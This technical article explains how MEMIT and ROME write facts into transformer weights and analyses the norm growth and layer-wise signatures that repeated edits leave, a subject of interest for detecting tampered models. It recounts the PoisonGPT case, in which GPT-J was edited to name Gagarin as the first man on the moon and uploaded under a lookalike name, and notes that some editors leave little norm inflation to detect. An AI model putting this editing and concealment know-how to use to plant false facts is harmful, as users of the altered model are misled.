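# Norm growth and spectral anomalies left in model weights by sequential and batched MEMIT edits

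## How MEMIT writes facts into weights

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) changes the facts that a large language model reproduces by altering its weights, the numbers learned in training. It uses a formula to compute the changes to a handful of weight matrices, without retraining the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced it in a 2022 paper of the same name and wrote 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. MEMIT extends ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits one fact at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues had published ROME earlier that year in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Both are locate-then-edit methods, in which the researcher picks a few layers that seem to matter for recalling facts, then computes an update for the weights there.

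In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of", "basketball". An edit changes the weights to make the model give a new object, such as "baseball", for one subject and relation. The model should give the new answer even when the question is reworded, and its answers about other subjects, such as Kobe Bryant's sport, should not change. An edit doesn't affect the model's size or speed, so it shows only in the model's answers and in the values in the edited matrices. After many edits, the norms of those matrices can grow well beyond their original values, and the model can stop working.

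### The matrix that receives the edit

A transformer, the architecture of these models, is a stack of layers. Each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) has a vector, its hidden state, and every layer adds two things to it. An attention module adds information from other tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) adds something that it computes from that token's vector alone. The MLP has two projections, which are plain matrices. The first, here A, widens the vector, typically to four times the width of the model; a nonlinear function σ acts on each entry; the second, W, brings the result back to the model's width:

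m = W σ(A γ(h))

Here h is the hidden state, γ is a normalisation step and m is the MLP's output. In GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model common in this research, the hidden state has 1,600 entries and the widened vector has 6,400. ROME and MEMIT edit the second projection matrix, W.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed interpreting the whole block as a memory with one cell per entry of the widened vector. Each cell has a key, which responds to a pattern in the input, and a value, a vector that the cell adds to the output in proportion to its activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a retrieval module that makes keys from the input and then sums their values.

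ROME and MEMIT use "key" and "value" slightly differently. The key is the entire widened vector that reaches W, and the value is the entire vector that W returns for it. This treats W as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972, in which W is the matrix that minimizes the total squared error between Wk and v over many pairs of keys k and values v. This view doesn't require individual neurons to represent individual facts.

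Meng and colleagues chose where to edit based on an experiment they call causal tracing. They ran GPT2-XL on 1,000 factual statements, added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model mostly lost the answer, and then restored selected internal states to see which brought the answer back. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability of the right object by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output its remembered properties. This is a hypothesis about storage, but the editing formula requires only that changing the MLP output at this point changes the answer.

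### One fact: ROME

Suppose that a key k for the subject and a wanted value v are already in hand. The key is easy to get: run the model on the subject's name behind several random prefixes and average the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v for k and disturbs the older pairs as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and the old values as the columns of V, the problem is

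minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

and a Lagrange multiplier gives the solution in closed form:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), with C = KKᵀ

The first factor is the residual, the difference between the desired value and the value the matrix currently returns. This column vector multiplies a row vector, so every column of the update is a multiple of the residual. The update therefore has rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying the update by k gives exactly the residual, so the edited matrix maps k to v. The inverse of C reduces the row vector's components in directions where ordinary keys are strong, so the update has little effect on ordinary text. Nobody outside the training run can list the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processes Wikipedia. The constant doesn't affect the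 update because C appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its scale cancels.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT

MEMIT gives up the exact constraint and treats old and new pairs alike, as terms in one sum of squared errors. Let K₀ and M₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and M₁ the keys and wanted values of u new facts, one per column. Meng and colleagues suppose that pre-training has left the present matrix W₀ at the least-squares optimum for the old pairs, which means that it satisfies the normal equation

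W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix W₀ + Δ should be the optimum for old and new pairs together, so it has to satisfy the corresponding equation for the joint set:

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

Multiply this out and subtract the first equation. The old values M₀ drop away, which is fortunate, since nobody has them. What remains is Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ. Write R for the residuals M₁ − W₀K₁ and C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ, and the update is

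Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

As in ROME, C₀ has to be estimated from a sample of text. MEMIT sets it to λ times the average of kkᵀ over that sample (the uncentred covariance of the keys). The editor chooses λ, using 15,000 for GPT-J. A large λ protects old behaviour. In Meng and colleagues' tests, specificity and fluency rose steadily with λ while edit success fell, and the combined score was highest near λ = 10,000.

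When Δ multiplies an input vector, the inverse matrix first rescales the vector, damping directions that are common in ordinary text. K₁ᵀ then takes the dot product of the result with each edited subject's key, giving u scores. R adds up the u residual vectors, weighted by those scores. The output is always a combination of these u vectors, so the rank of Δ cannot exceed the number of facts in the batch. It can be lower, for instance when two residuals are parallel. The rank also cannot exceed the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 1,600 in GPT2-XL. A batch of 10,000 facts can therefore change the output in every direction, while a batch of ten produces a Δ of rank ten or less.

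For a single fact, MEMIT's formula matches ROME's except that it divides the product of residual and row by 1 + q instead of q, where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The edited matrix therefore closes only the fraction q/(1 + q) of the gap, and a larger λ increases the shortfall by making q smaller. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes both methods as preserving old outputs while memorising new ones, with ROME using an equality constraint and MEMIT using least squares. Gupta and colleagues individually edited 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, in one layer of each model, using a more stable variant of ROME. On a score that combines edit success, success on reworded prompts and preservation of neighbouring facts, ROME and MEMIT both reached 92.34 on GPT-J, and they reached 89.57 and 89.51 respectively on GPT2-XL. Gupta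 and colleagues also derived a batch version of the equality-constrained update, so the ability to batch edits does not distinguish the two objectives.

MEMIT, introduced in 2022, made it possible to edit thousands of facts at once. After one update with 10,000 CounterFact facts, GPT-J preferred the new object to the true one in 98.9% of cases on the original prompt and in 88.6% on reworded prompts. On related subjects that should have stayed the same, it preferred the correct answer in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the same model preferred the new object in 50.2% of cases on the original prompt, and its text about the edited subjects bore almost no resemblance to reference articles.

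### From a wanted answer to a wanted vector

The formula requires the wanted values, such as the vector that makes GPT-J continue with "baseball", and MEMIT finds each one by gradient descent. It starts with the hidden state h at the subject's last token, in the last of the layers to be edited, and adds a correction δ. It then adjusts δ in small steps to raise the probability of the new object, averaged over copies of the prompt that follow different random prefixes. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The result, z = h + δ, is the hidden state that would convey the new fact if it replaced h.

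On GPT-J the search runs for 25 steps, and Meng and colleagues keep the length of δ below three quarters of the length of h, so a longer hidden state permits a longer correction. ROME's search optimises the output of one MLP instead of the hidden state. It also adds a penalty that keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was, so that the model still treats Jordan as a person. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, the search took about six and a half hours and the matrix algebra took less than one.

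MEMIT then spreads the correction over several layers, because Meng and colleagues expected smaller changes in each matrix to do less damage. Let L be the last edited layer. The editor works upward from the first. At layer l it measures how far the hidden state at L still is from z, and takes as that layer's residual

r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

where h is now the current hidden state at L. These residuals, one per fact, form the matrix R for layer l; the layer's own keys and covariance complete the formula. After updating the layer, the editor runs the model again, since a change low in the stack alters the activations above it, and moves up one layer.

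With GPT-J's six edited layers, layer 3 is assigned one sixth of the gap, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 is assigned the entire remainder. All six would contribute equally if each closed its full share, but least squares usually closes less, which leaves more for later layers. For illustration, if each layer closed only half of its assigned share and nothing else changed along the way, layer 8 would be assigned about 45% of the original gap, compared with 17% for layer 3. Although the split is meant to be even, the formula alone gives reason to expect the largest share to fall on the last edited layer.

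Gupta and colleagues point out that spreading edits across layers is a separate step, which one can leave out of MEMIT or add to ROME. In their tests, single-layer MEMIT worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT2-XL, 4,096 on GPT-J and 256 on Llama-2-7B. Beyond those sizes, editing several layers worked better than editing one on the two GPT models, but not on Llama-2-7B.

### Which layers

The table gives the usual settings. Those for the first three models come from *AlphaEdit* (2024), which proposes a later locate-then-edit method and follows MEMIT's configuration for the two GPT models among them. The settings for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, come from the MEMIT paper. The layer counts for the three GPT models come from the ROME paper, and Llama-3-8B has 32 layers according to its published configuration.

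| Model | Layers in the model | Layers edited | λ | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 13–17 | 20,000 | 20 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 3–8 | 15,000 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4–8 | 15,000 | 25 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 6–10 | 20,000 | 20 |

Each of these sets consists of consecutive layers in the first two fifths of the model. In GPT2-XL, the five edited matrices are 1,600 by 6,400 each and together contain about 51 million weights, only about 3.4% of the model.

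These layers are a setting in the editor that anyone can change. Meng and colleagues took the range for GPT-J from causal tracing and found that editing late MLP layers worked considerably worse, so there is a practical reason to stay near the defaults, although the algebra does not require it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME as editing "a prespecified MLP layer" and gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, while the MEMIT paper gives layer 5. Perhaps one paper counts layers from 1 and the other from 0 (the ROME paper's by-layer results start at 0). Anyone looking for an edit in a particular matrix should allow for this possible off-by-one difference.

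### Batches, sequences and the size of a matrix

A batch edit writes many facts in one joint update, as in the derivation above. Sequential edits are applied one after another to the same model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines each step as applying the next request to the model that the previous step produced. A request may hold one fact or a whole batch, so 10,000 facts can be written in one update, in 100 updates of 100 facts each, or in 10,000 single-fact updates. In a sequence, W₀ in the formula is the matrix produced by the previous edit, and the schedule affects the final matrix.

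Measuring how much a matrix has changed requires a measure of its size. One such measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a Frobenius norm of √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07.

The norm is a single number and says nothing about direction. The singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps that information. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

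M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in the form that Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use to look for edits in weights. Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value; the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention the parts stand in order of strength, and the space that the first few directions span is the dominant singular subspace. The example matrix splits into a part with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and a part with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their singular values are √45 and √5, about 6.71 and 2.24. The squares, 45 and 5, add up to 50 again, which holds for every matrix: the Frobenius norm is also the root of the sum of the squared singular values.

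Suppose we edit this matrix with ROME's formula, using the identity matrix for C to keep the numbers simple. The matrix maps the key (1, 0) to (3, 4), and we want it to map that key to (6, 8). The residual is (3, 4), and the edited matrix has rows (6, 0) and (8, 5). Its norm is √125, about 11.18, so the norm ratio (the norm after editing divided by the norm before) is 1.58. The singular values become 10.83 and 2.77, and the first input direction rotates about 22 degrees towards the edited key. If the wanted value were (0, 0) instead, the same formula would reduce the norm to 5. The update rule for a single fact therefore does not guarantee that the norm grows, so the growth in edited models has to be measured and explained.

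### Why anyone would look for edits

Model hubs such as Hugging Face let anyone upload a copy of an open model and claim that it is the unmodified original. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the model. The edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language. This is weak evidence that such edits go unnoticed, since a changed fact about the moon should have little effect on a toxicity test, and Huynh and Hardouin's company was advertising a product for certifying where models come from. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled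 the repository after Huynh and Hardouin made the experiment public. In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that editing poses a broader safety risk because the tools are free and need only one example per fact, ten MEMIT edits to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model take under three minutes, and hubs do not check whether an uploaded model was made the way its page claims. To the objection that editing damages models too much to be useful to attackers, they respond that later versions of the editors repair most of the damage. That is plausible for a handful of edits, but for thousands it depends on the editor and the schedule. They add that existing detectors check a model's outputs or internal activations against a list of suspect facts, which someone must already have, and they call for methods that find edits in the weights themselves.

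## How far the norms grow, and in which layers

The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices rises when researchers apply MEMIT repeatedly to one model. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT2-XL and to GPT-J with each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, PMET (a later relative of MEMIT that edits the same layers) and MEND (which uses a separately trained network to predict the weight changes). The norm rose with all four. Gupta and colleagues name neither the edit dataset nor the batch size in their main text, and they show the growth as curves, so their result is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

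In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in 100 updates of 100 facts each. MEMIT raised the norms of the edited matrices, in layers 4 to 8, to more than ten times their original values. AlphaEdit, which edits the same layers, roughly doubled them. Gupta and colleagues also report that the norm rose with every edit. Each of these edits was an update of 100 facts, so a single fact written alone might still lower the norm.

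The published version of the same paper, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), adds two variations that show how much the growth depends on the editor's settings. In the first, Gupta and colleagues stopped the search for the target value once the new object became the most probable continuation of every prompt used in the search. MEMIT's norms on Llama-3-8B then grew about threefold instead of more than tenfold. They still considered this too much, so they also added an explicit penalty on the norm of the update.

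The other variation removes such a penalty from AlphaEdit, which normally has one. The norm then grew so fast that after 300 edits, or three updates of 100 facts each, it exceeded the largest number the software could represent. Gupta and colleagues take this overflow as evidence that editors need to control the norm. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the penalty also adds the identity to a matrix that AlphaEdit must invert. Without that term, the rank of the matrix is no higher than the number of facts edited so far, which is far too low for an inverse to exist. Some or all of the overflow could therefore be a numerical failure, with little bearing on how norms grow in a working editor.

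### Tenfold in one model, 200-fold in another

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure. They tracked the edited matrix in layer 3 of GPT-J while MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts. Its norm rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66, a norm ratio of almost 199. The table gives their values at every 2,000 edits, with ratios calculated from them. The last column is for MEMIT with REVIVE, their add-on that removes the parts of each update that would disturb the matrix's dominant singular subspace.

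| Facts edited | Norm (MEMIT) | Norm ratio | Ratio of L1 norms | Norm ratio with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 53.0 | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| 4,000 | 8,649.95 | 82.0 | 2.5 | 1.48 |
| 6,000 | 13,012.32 | 123.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 |
| 8,000 | 13,871.72 | 131.5 | 3.6 | 1.53 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 198.5 | 5.7 | 1.55 |

The figure is 199 here and something over 10 on Llama-3-8B, even though the number of facts and the dataset are the same. The schedule is probably the same too, since Zhang and colleagues use 100 updates of 100 facts in their main experiments, although they don't repeat the batch size for this table. The usual value of λ is 15,000 for both models.

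The kind of norm doesn't explain the difference either, because both papers measure the Frobenius norm. Zhang and colleagues call theirs the L2 norm, which can also mean the largest singular value, but their starting values for GPT-J fit the Frobenius norm. The edited matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million weights. If the starting L2 norm of 105.51 is the Frobenius norm, the root-mean-square weight is 0.0129. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, starts at 688,000, so the average absolute weight is 0.0103. That is 0.80 times the root-mean-square weight, as expected for weights with a roughly normal distribution.

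The remaining differences are the model and the layer, and this comparison changes both at once. The Llama figure is also a lower bound for a group of matrices, while the GPT-J figure is an exact value for one. A difference between the models may contribute to the gap. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors that the value search produces on the unedited models and found an average length of about 63 in GPT-J and 5.3 in Llama-3-8B. Longer values require larger updates, all else being equal. But the size of an update also depends on the length and covariance of the keys, and these differ between the models too. The cause of the gap is still unknown, and neither the tenfold nor the 200-fold figure is a constant of MEMIT.

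The measured growth also depends heavily on the choice of norm. By the L1 norm, the same GPT-J matrix grew less than sixfold. The Frobenius norm grew far more, and because squaring gives large weights more influence, the difference means that a small share of the weights took most of the growth. The two norms also set a lower bound on the largest weight, since the sum of the squared weights cannot exceed the largest absolute weight multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. After 10,000 edits, the sum of squares is about 439 million and the sum of absolute values is 3.92 million, so some weight must have reached an absolute value of at least about 112. A typical weight in this matrix began near 0.01, and the Frobenius norm of the entire original matrix was only 105.51.

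A plausible reason is the inverse covariance in the update formula, which magnifies the update along input directions that are rare in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The GPT2-XL curves in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) show L1 norms, so ratios computed from them are not comparable with ratios of Frobenius norms.

The published curves also differ in shape. In the GPT-J table, growth is steepest at the start. Assuming 100 facts per update, the first 20 updates multiply the norm by 53, an average of 22% per update, and the other 80 multiply it by 3.7, or 1.7% per update. At the initial rate, all 100 updates would have multiplied the norm by about 400 million. The later growth is uneven. The norm rises 7% between 6,000 and 8,000 facts and 51% over the next 2,000.

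Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the norm grew roughly exponentially with the number of MEMIT edits in both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, with straight lines fitting the logarithm of the norm ratio well. Their set-up also differed, in that they wrote one fact per update and, for this part of their work, replaced the key covariance C with the identity matrix. The GPT-J table is good reason not to extrapolate their trend to 10,000 facts written in batches. The next section covers their explanation for the exponential growth.

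### The profile over depth

Gupta, Fang and colleagues compared the norms of the edited GPT2-XL matrices with those of the model's other matrices after 100, 500 and 2,000 edits. The norms rose in the edited layers and stayed constant everywhere else. The Llama-3-8B experiments showed the same pattern after 5,000 and 10,000 edits. After editing, the norms of the second MLP projections are ordinary up to layer 3, very high from layer 4 to layer 8, and ordinary again from layer 9.

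MEMIT adds its update only to the matrices it selects, so all the others keep exactly their original values. A constant norm alone wouldn't prove that a matrix is unchanged, since different matrices can have the same norm. Llama-3-8B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, four in the attention module and three in the MLP (one more than in the MLP of GPT models). With the usual settings, MEMIT changes five of these 224 matrices, one in each of layers 4 to 8. The other six matrices in each of those layers are identical to the originals, which makes a comparison with the base checkpoint worthwhile.

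The position of the raised block depends on the editor. These are the layers that Gupta, Fang and colleagues edited, counting from 0:

| Editor | GPT2-XL (layers 0–47) | GPT-J (layers 0–27) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17 | 5 |
| MEMIT and PMET | 13–17 | 3–8 |
| MEND | 45–47 | 25–27 |

The position of the edited layers does not distinguish MEMIT from PMET, and ROME's single edited layer falls within their range. MEND changes the last three layers, where MEMIT-style edits worked considerably worse in the MEMIT paper's experiments.

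The norms probably grow unevenly across the edited layers, because MEMIT assigns the last one whatever part of the correction the earlier layers failed to deliver. The papers plot norms layer by layer without tabulating them, but one measurement on Llama-3-8B also suggests uneven growth. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added up the lengths of the vectors that all attention and MLP modules contribute to the hidden state. Layer 8 alone supplied almost 40% of the total, and all the edited layers together supplied 85%, so layers 4 to 7 averaged about 11% each. With AlphaEdit, layer 8's share went from 1% to 7%.

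This is indirect evidence about the weights. The length of a layer's output depends on the key that enters the matrix as well as on the matrix, and by layer 8 the keys come from hidden states that four edited layers have already altered. The first edited layer can also grow substantially. In GPT-J, the matrix whose norm grew 199-fold is in layer 3, the lowest of the six layers that MEMIT edits. The norm ratio can also vary between layers because the matrices start with different norms. Growth is therefore likely, but not certain, to peak at the last edited layer, and no published work gives a basis for expecting a particular ratio between neighbouring layers.

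### Ordinary fine-tuning

Further training can raise weight norms too. Gupta, Fang and colleagues also examined three versions of Llama-2-7B that another group had trained. That group continued pretraining the first on 20 billion tokens of Python code and fine-tuned all the weights of the second on 110,000 programming questions and answers. They trained the third on the same questions and answers with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank correction for each matrix. The Frobenius norms of the attention and MLP matrices rose in all three versions.

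Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers, and their norms rise together, while an editor raises the norms of a few matrices and leaves the neighbouring ones unchanged. Gupta and colleagues believe this is why norm growth does no harm in fine-tuning, since the matrices keep their proportions to one another. They did not test this explanation, for instance by scaling up a few matrices of a fine-tuned model.

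Three training runs on one model, all about programming, can't establish that fine-tuning always raises norms, and Gupta and colleagues say that their study is not exhaustive. Fine-tuning could also lower norms, because many training recipes include weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. If this shrinkage outweighs the growth from gradient updates, the norm falls. The location of the growth doesn't always distinguish MEMIT from fine-tuning either, since people sometimes fine-tune only a few layers, and Gupta and colleagues report that the norm rises in this case as well. A short block of enlarged matrices in an otherwise untouched model therefore suggests that someone changed those layers on purpose, but doesn't show that they used MEMIT.

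### Why growth is common but not inevitable

Adding an update to a matrix can make it larger or smaller. Gupta, Fang and colleagues point to the triangle inequality, which limits the new norm in both directions:

‖W‖ − ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖W + Δ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + ‖Δ‖

If W has norm 100 and the update Δ has norm 10, the norm of W + Δ can be anywhere from 90, when Δ is a negative multiple of W, to 110, when Δ is a positive multiple.

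An exact formula shows what happens in between. Let ⟨W, Δ⟩ stand for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of W and Δ. Expanding the square of each entry of W + Δ and adding up gives

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩

If the update is orthogonal to the existing weights (⟨W, Δ⟩ = 0), the last term vanishes and the squared norm rises by exactly ‖Δ‖². In the example, 100² + 10² = 10,100, so the norm rises to about 100.5. The norm shrinks only if ⟨W, Δ⟩ is below −‖Δ‖²/2, which in the example means a cosine below −0.05 between the two matrices, each treated as a vector.

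That is a small negative number, but chance alone would almost never produce it. GPT-J's edited matrix has 67 million entries, and the cosine between two random lists of that length is typically about 0.0001, positive or negative. MEMIT's updates are not random, since the editor computes them from the current weights. The calculation shows only that we should expect the norm to grow unless something about an update makes it cancel the existing weights. This may partly explain why norms rose under editors as different as MEND and MEMIT, and under fine-tuning.

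An editor can avoid the growth by design. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the Frobenius norm of the edited matrix W in Llama-3-8B over a sequence of CounterFact edits in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*. ROME and MEMIT raised the norm substantially, and the stabilised editors AlphaEdit and RECT raised it less. Their method, MOSE, multiplies W from the left by an orthogonal matrix R instead of adding an update to it. R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so each column of RW is as long as the same column of W. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared column lengths, so it stays the same after any number of edits.

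MOSE is limited to turning the output for a key and can't lengthen it, because RWk always has the same length as Wk. Xu and colleagues report that this was enough for MOSE to beat existing editors by 12.08% in sequential editing across three models, while keeping 95.73% of the models' general abilities. The REVIVE results also show that a model can hold thousands of new facts without a large increase in norm. After 10,000 edits with REVIVE, the norm of GPT-J's layer 3 matrix had risen by only 55%, yet the model preferred the new object in 97.63% of CounterFact cases, compared with 54.03% for plain MEMIT. Someone who checks a suspect checkpoint for inflated norms could easily miss edits like these.

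The same two formulas give an idea of how large MEMIT's updates must have been. If GPT-J received its 10,000 facts in 100 updates, the triangle inequality implies that the average update had a norm at least 1.97 times that of the original matrix, since even perfectly aligned updates would have had to supply the whole increase of 197.5 times the original norm. For tenfold growth, as on Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.09 times. If the updates were uncorrelated with one another and with the original weights, their squared norms would add up instead, and a typical update's norm would have to be about 20 times that of the original matrix on GPT-J and about equal to it on Llama-3-8B.

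If the updates were uncorrelated and constant in size, the norm would eventually grow with the square root of the number of updates. From a ratio of 53 at 2,000 facts, the GPT-J matrix would then have reached about 118 at 10,000. It reached 199, so the later updates must have been larger than the early ones or must have reinforced what earlier updates had added.

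## Why each edit makes the next one larger

Later updates in a sequence may be larger than early ones because each edit enlarges the matrix, and a larger matrix leads the editor to compute a larger update. Liu, Zhu and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (February 2026), which they later revised and retitled *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. They derive a formula for how one edit changes the norm, which is exact for the simplified editor they analyse, and combine it with measured trends to predict exponential growth. The prediction depends on those trends, which may not hold for MEMIT as people normally run it.

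### The effect of one edit

The simplified editor is ROME with the key covariance C replaced by the identity matrix. Write v_old = Wk for the value that the matrix currently returns for the key k, and v_new for the wanted value. The update is then

Δ = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The squared norm after the edit is ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩, as in the previous section, so we need the last two terms. The Frobenius norm of a column times a row is the product of their lengths, which gives

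‖Δ‖² = ‖v_new − v_old‖² / ‖k‖²

For any column a and row bᵀ, ⟨W, abᵀ⟩ equals aᵀWb. Here b is k, up to the factor 1/‖k‖², and Wk is the old value, so

⟨W, Δ⟩ = (v_new − v_old)ᵀ v_old / ‖k‖²

Adding the first expression to twice the second puts ‖v_new − v_old‖² + 2(v_new − v_old)ᵀv_old over ‖k‖². When we multiply this out, the products of v_new and v_old cancel and leave ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖². The result is Liu and colleagues' lemma:

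‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Geometrically, the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of a matrix's outputs over any orthonormal basis of inputs. If one basis vector points along k, the update maps all the others to zero, so only the output along k changes, from v_old/‖k‖ to v_new/‖k‖.

The formula holds for the small matrix from the first section. That matrix had a squared norm of 50 and mapped the key (1, 0) to (3, 4), a value with squared length 25. Changing the value to (6, 8), which has squared length 100, raises the squared norm by 75, from 50 to 125. Changing it to (0, 0) instead lowers the squared norm to 25.

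An edit therefore reduces the matrix's norm whenever the new value is shorter than the old one. Yet Gupta and colleagues saw the norm rise with each of their 100-fact updates to Llama-3-8B. If the lemma is a fair guide to MEMIT, new values would have to be longer than old ones on average.

An edit can be expected to lengthen the value it changes. The value search adds a correction δ to what the model already computes, so v_new = v_old + δ and the squared length changes by ‖δ‖² + 2δᵀv_old. A correction at right angles to the old value always makes it longer. A correction as long as the old value makes it shorter only if the two point more than 120 degrees apart. In GPT-J, where values have 4,096 entries, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. The search isn't random, and erasing an old answer may well require a correction that points partly against the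 old value. But the growth would stop only if the corrections for most facts in a batch pointed strongly against their old values.

### From one edit to exponential growth

The lemma alone doesn't imply exponential growth, which requires the gap between new and old values to widen as the matrix grows. If new values exceeded old ones by the same amount each time, the squared norm would rise by a constant amount per edit, and the norm would grow roughly as the square root of the number of edits.

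Liu and colleagues looked for such a widening in their sequential edits. They found that the length of the keys barely changed over the sequence, so they replace 1/‖k‖² with a constant K. At several points in the sequence they also plotted the average squared lengths of the new and old values against ‖W‖², and straight lines fitted both:

average ‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new ‖W‖² + b_new

average ‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old ‖W‖² + b_old

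The slope s_new was consistently larger than s_old. Now let x_n be the expected squared norm after n edits. Putting the two lines into the lemma gives

x_n ≈ x_{n−1} + K(s_new − s_old) x_{n−1} + K(b_new − b_old)

This is easier to solve with two abbreviations, ρ = 1 + K(s_new − s_old) and γ = (b_new − b_old)/(s_new − s_old). The equation becomes x_n ≈ ρx_{n−1} + (ρ − 1)γ, and adding γ to both sides turns it into

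x_n + γ ≈ ρ (x_{n−1} + γ)

Each edit multiplies the quantity x + γ by ρ. After n edits,

x_n ≈ ρⁿ x₀ + γ(ρⁿ − 1)

Since s_new is larger than s_old, ρ is greater than 1. If x₀ + γ is also positive, the squared norm grows exponentially, and the norm itself eventually grows by a factor of √ρ per edit. Liu and colleagues' proposition omits the condition on x₀ + γ. The condition is that, on the fitted lines, new values are already longer than old ones in the unedited model. This is probably true, for the reason given above, but if it were false, the equation would predict shrinkage.

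Liu and colleagues measure the widening gap without deriving it, but the architecture suggests an explanation. Later layers normalise the hidden state before using it, so their output depends mostly on its direction. Turning a hidden state by 45 degrees takes a perpendicular correction as long as the hidden state itself, so a hidden state ten times longer needs a correction ten times longer. As the edited matrices grow, their outputs make up more of the hidden state (85% of the summed output lengths in the MEMIT-edited Llama-3-8B in the previous section), and the hidden state gets longer. A correction that was big enough for the first edit then no longer changes the answer. MEMIT's limit on the correction does not prevent this, because the limit is a fraction of the hidden state's length and rises with it.

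### How strong the evidence for exponential growth is

The main evidence is the curve fitting. If the norm grows exponentially, the logarithm of the norm ratio should follow a straight line, and Liu and colleagues report a high R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) for their fits on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J.

A high R² is weak evidence of exponential growth, since almost any steadily rising curve will produce one. If a norm grew tenfold by adding the same amount with each edit, its growth would be linear, but a straight line fitted to its logarithm would still have an R² of about 0.93. If the norm only doubled, the R² would be 0.99. A better test would compare the exponential curve with linear and square-root curves on the same data, or fit the curve to the first half of a run and use it to predict the second.

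The fits of value length against matrix norm add less information than they seem to, because the lemma is an identity. If keys have constant length, the gap between the squared lengths of new and old values equals the increase in the squared norm multiplied by a constant. Finding that the gap grows in proportion to ‖W‖² is therefore nearly the same as finding that the norm grows exponentially. Exponential growth follows only if one grants the measured trends, although Liu and colleagues describe their result as a formal proof of it.

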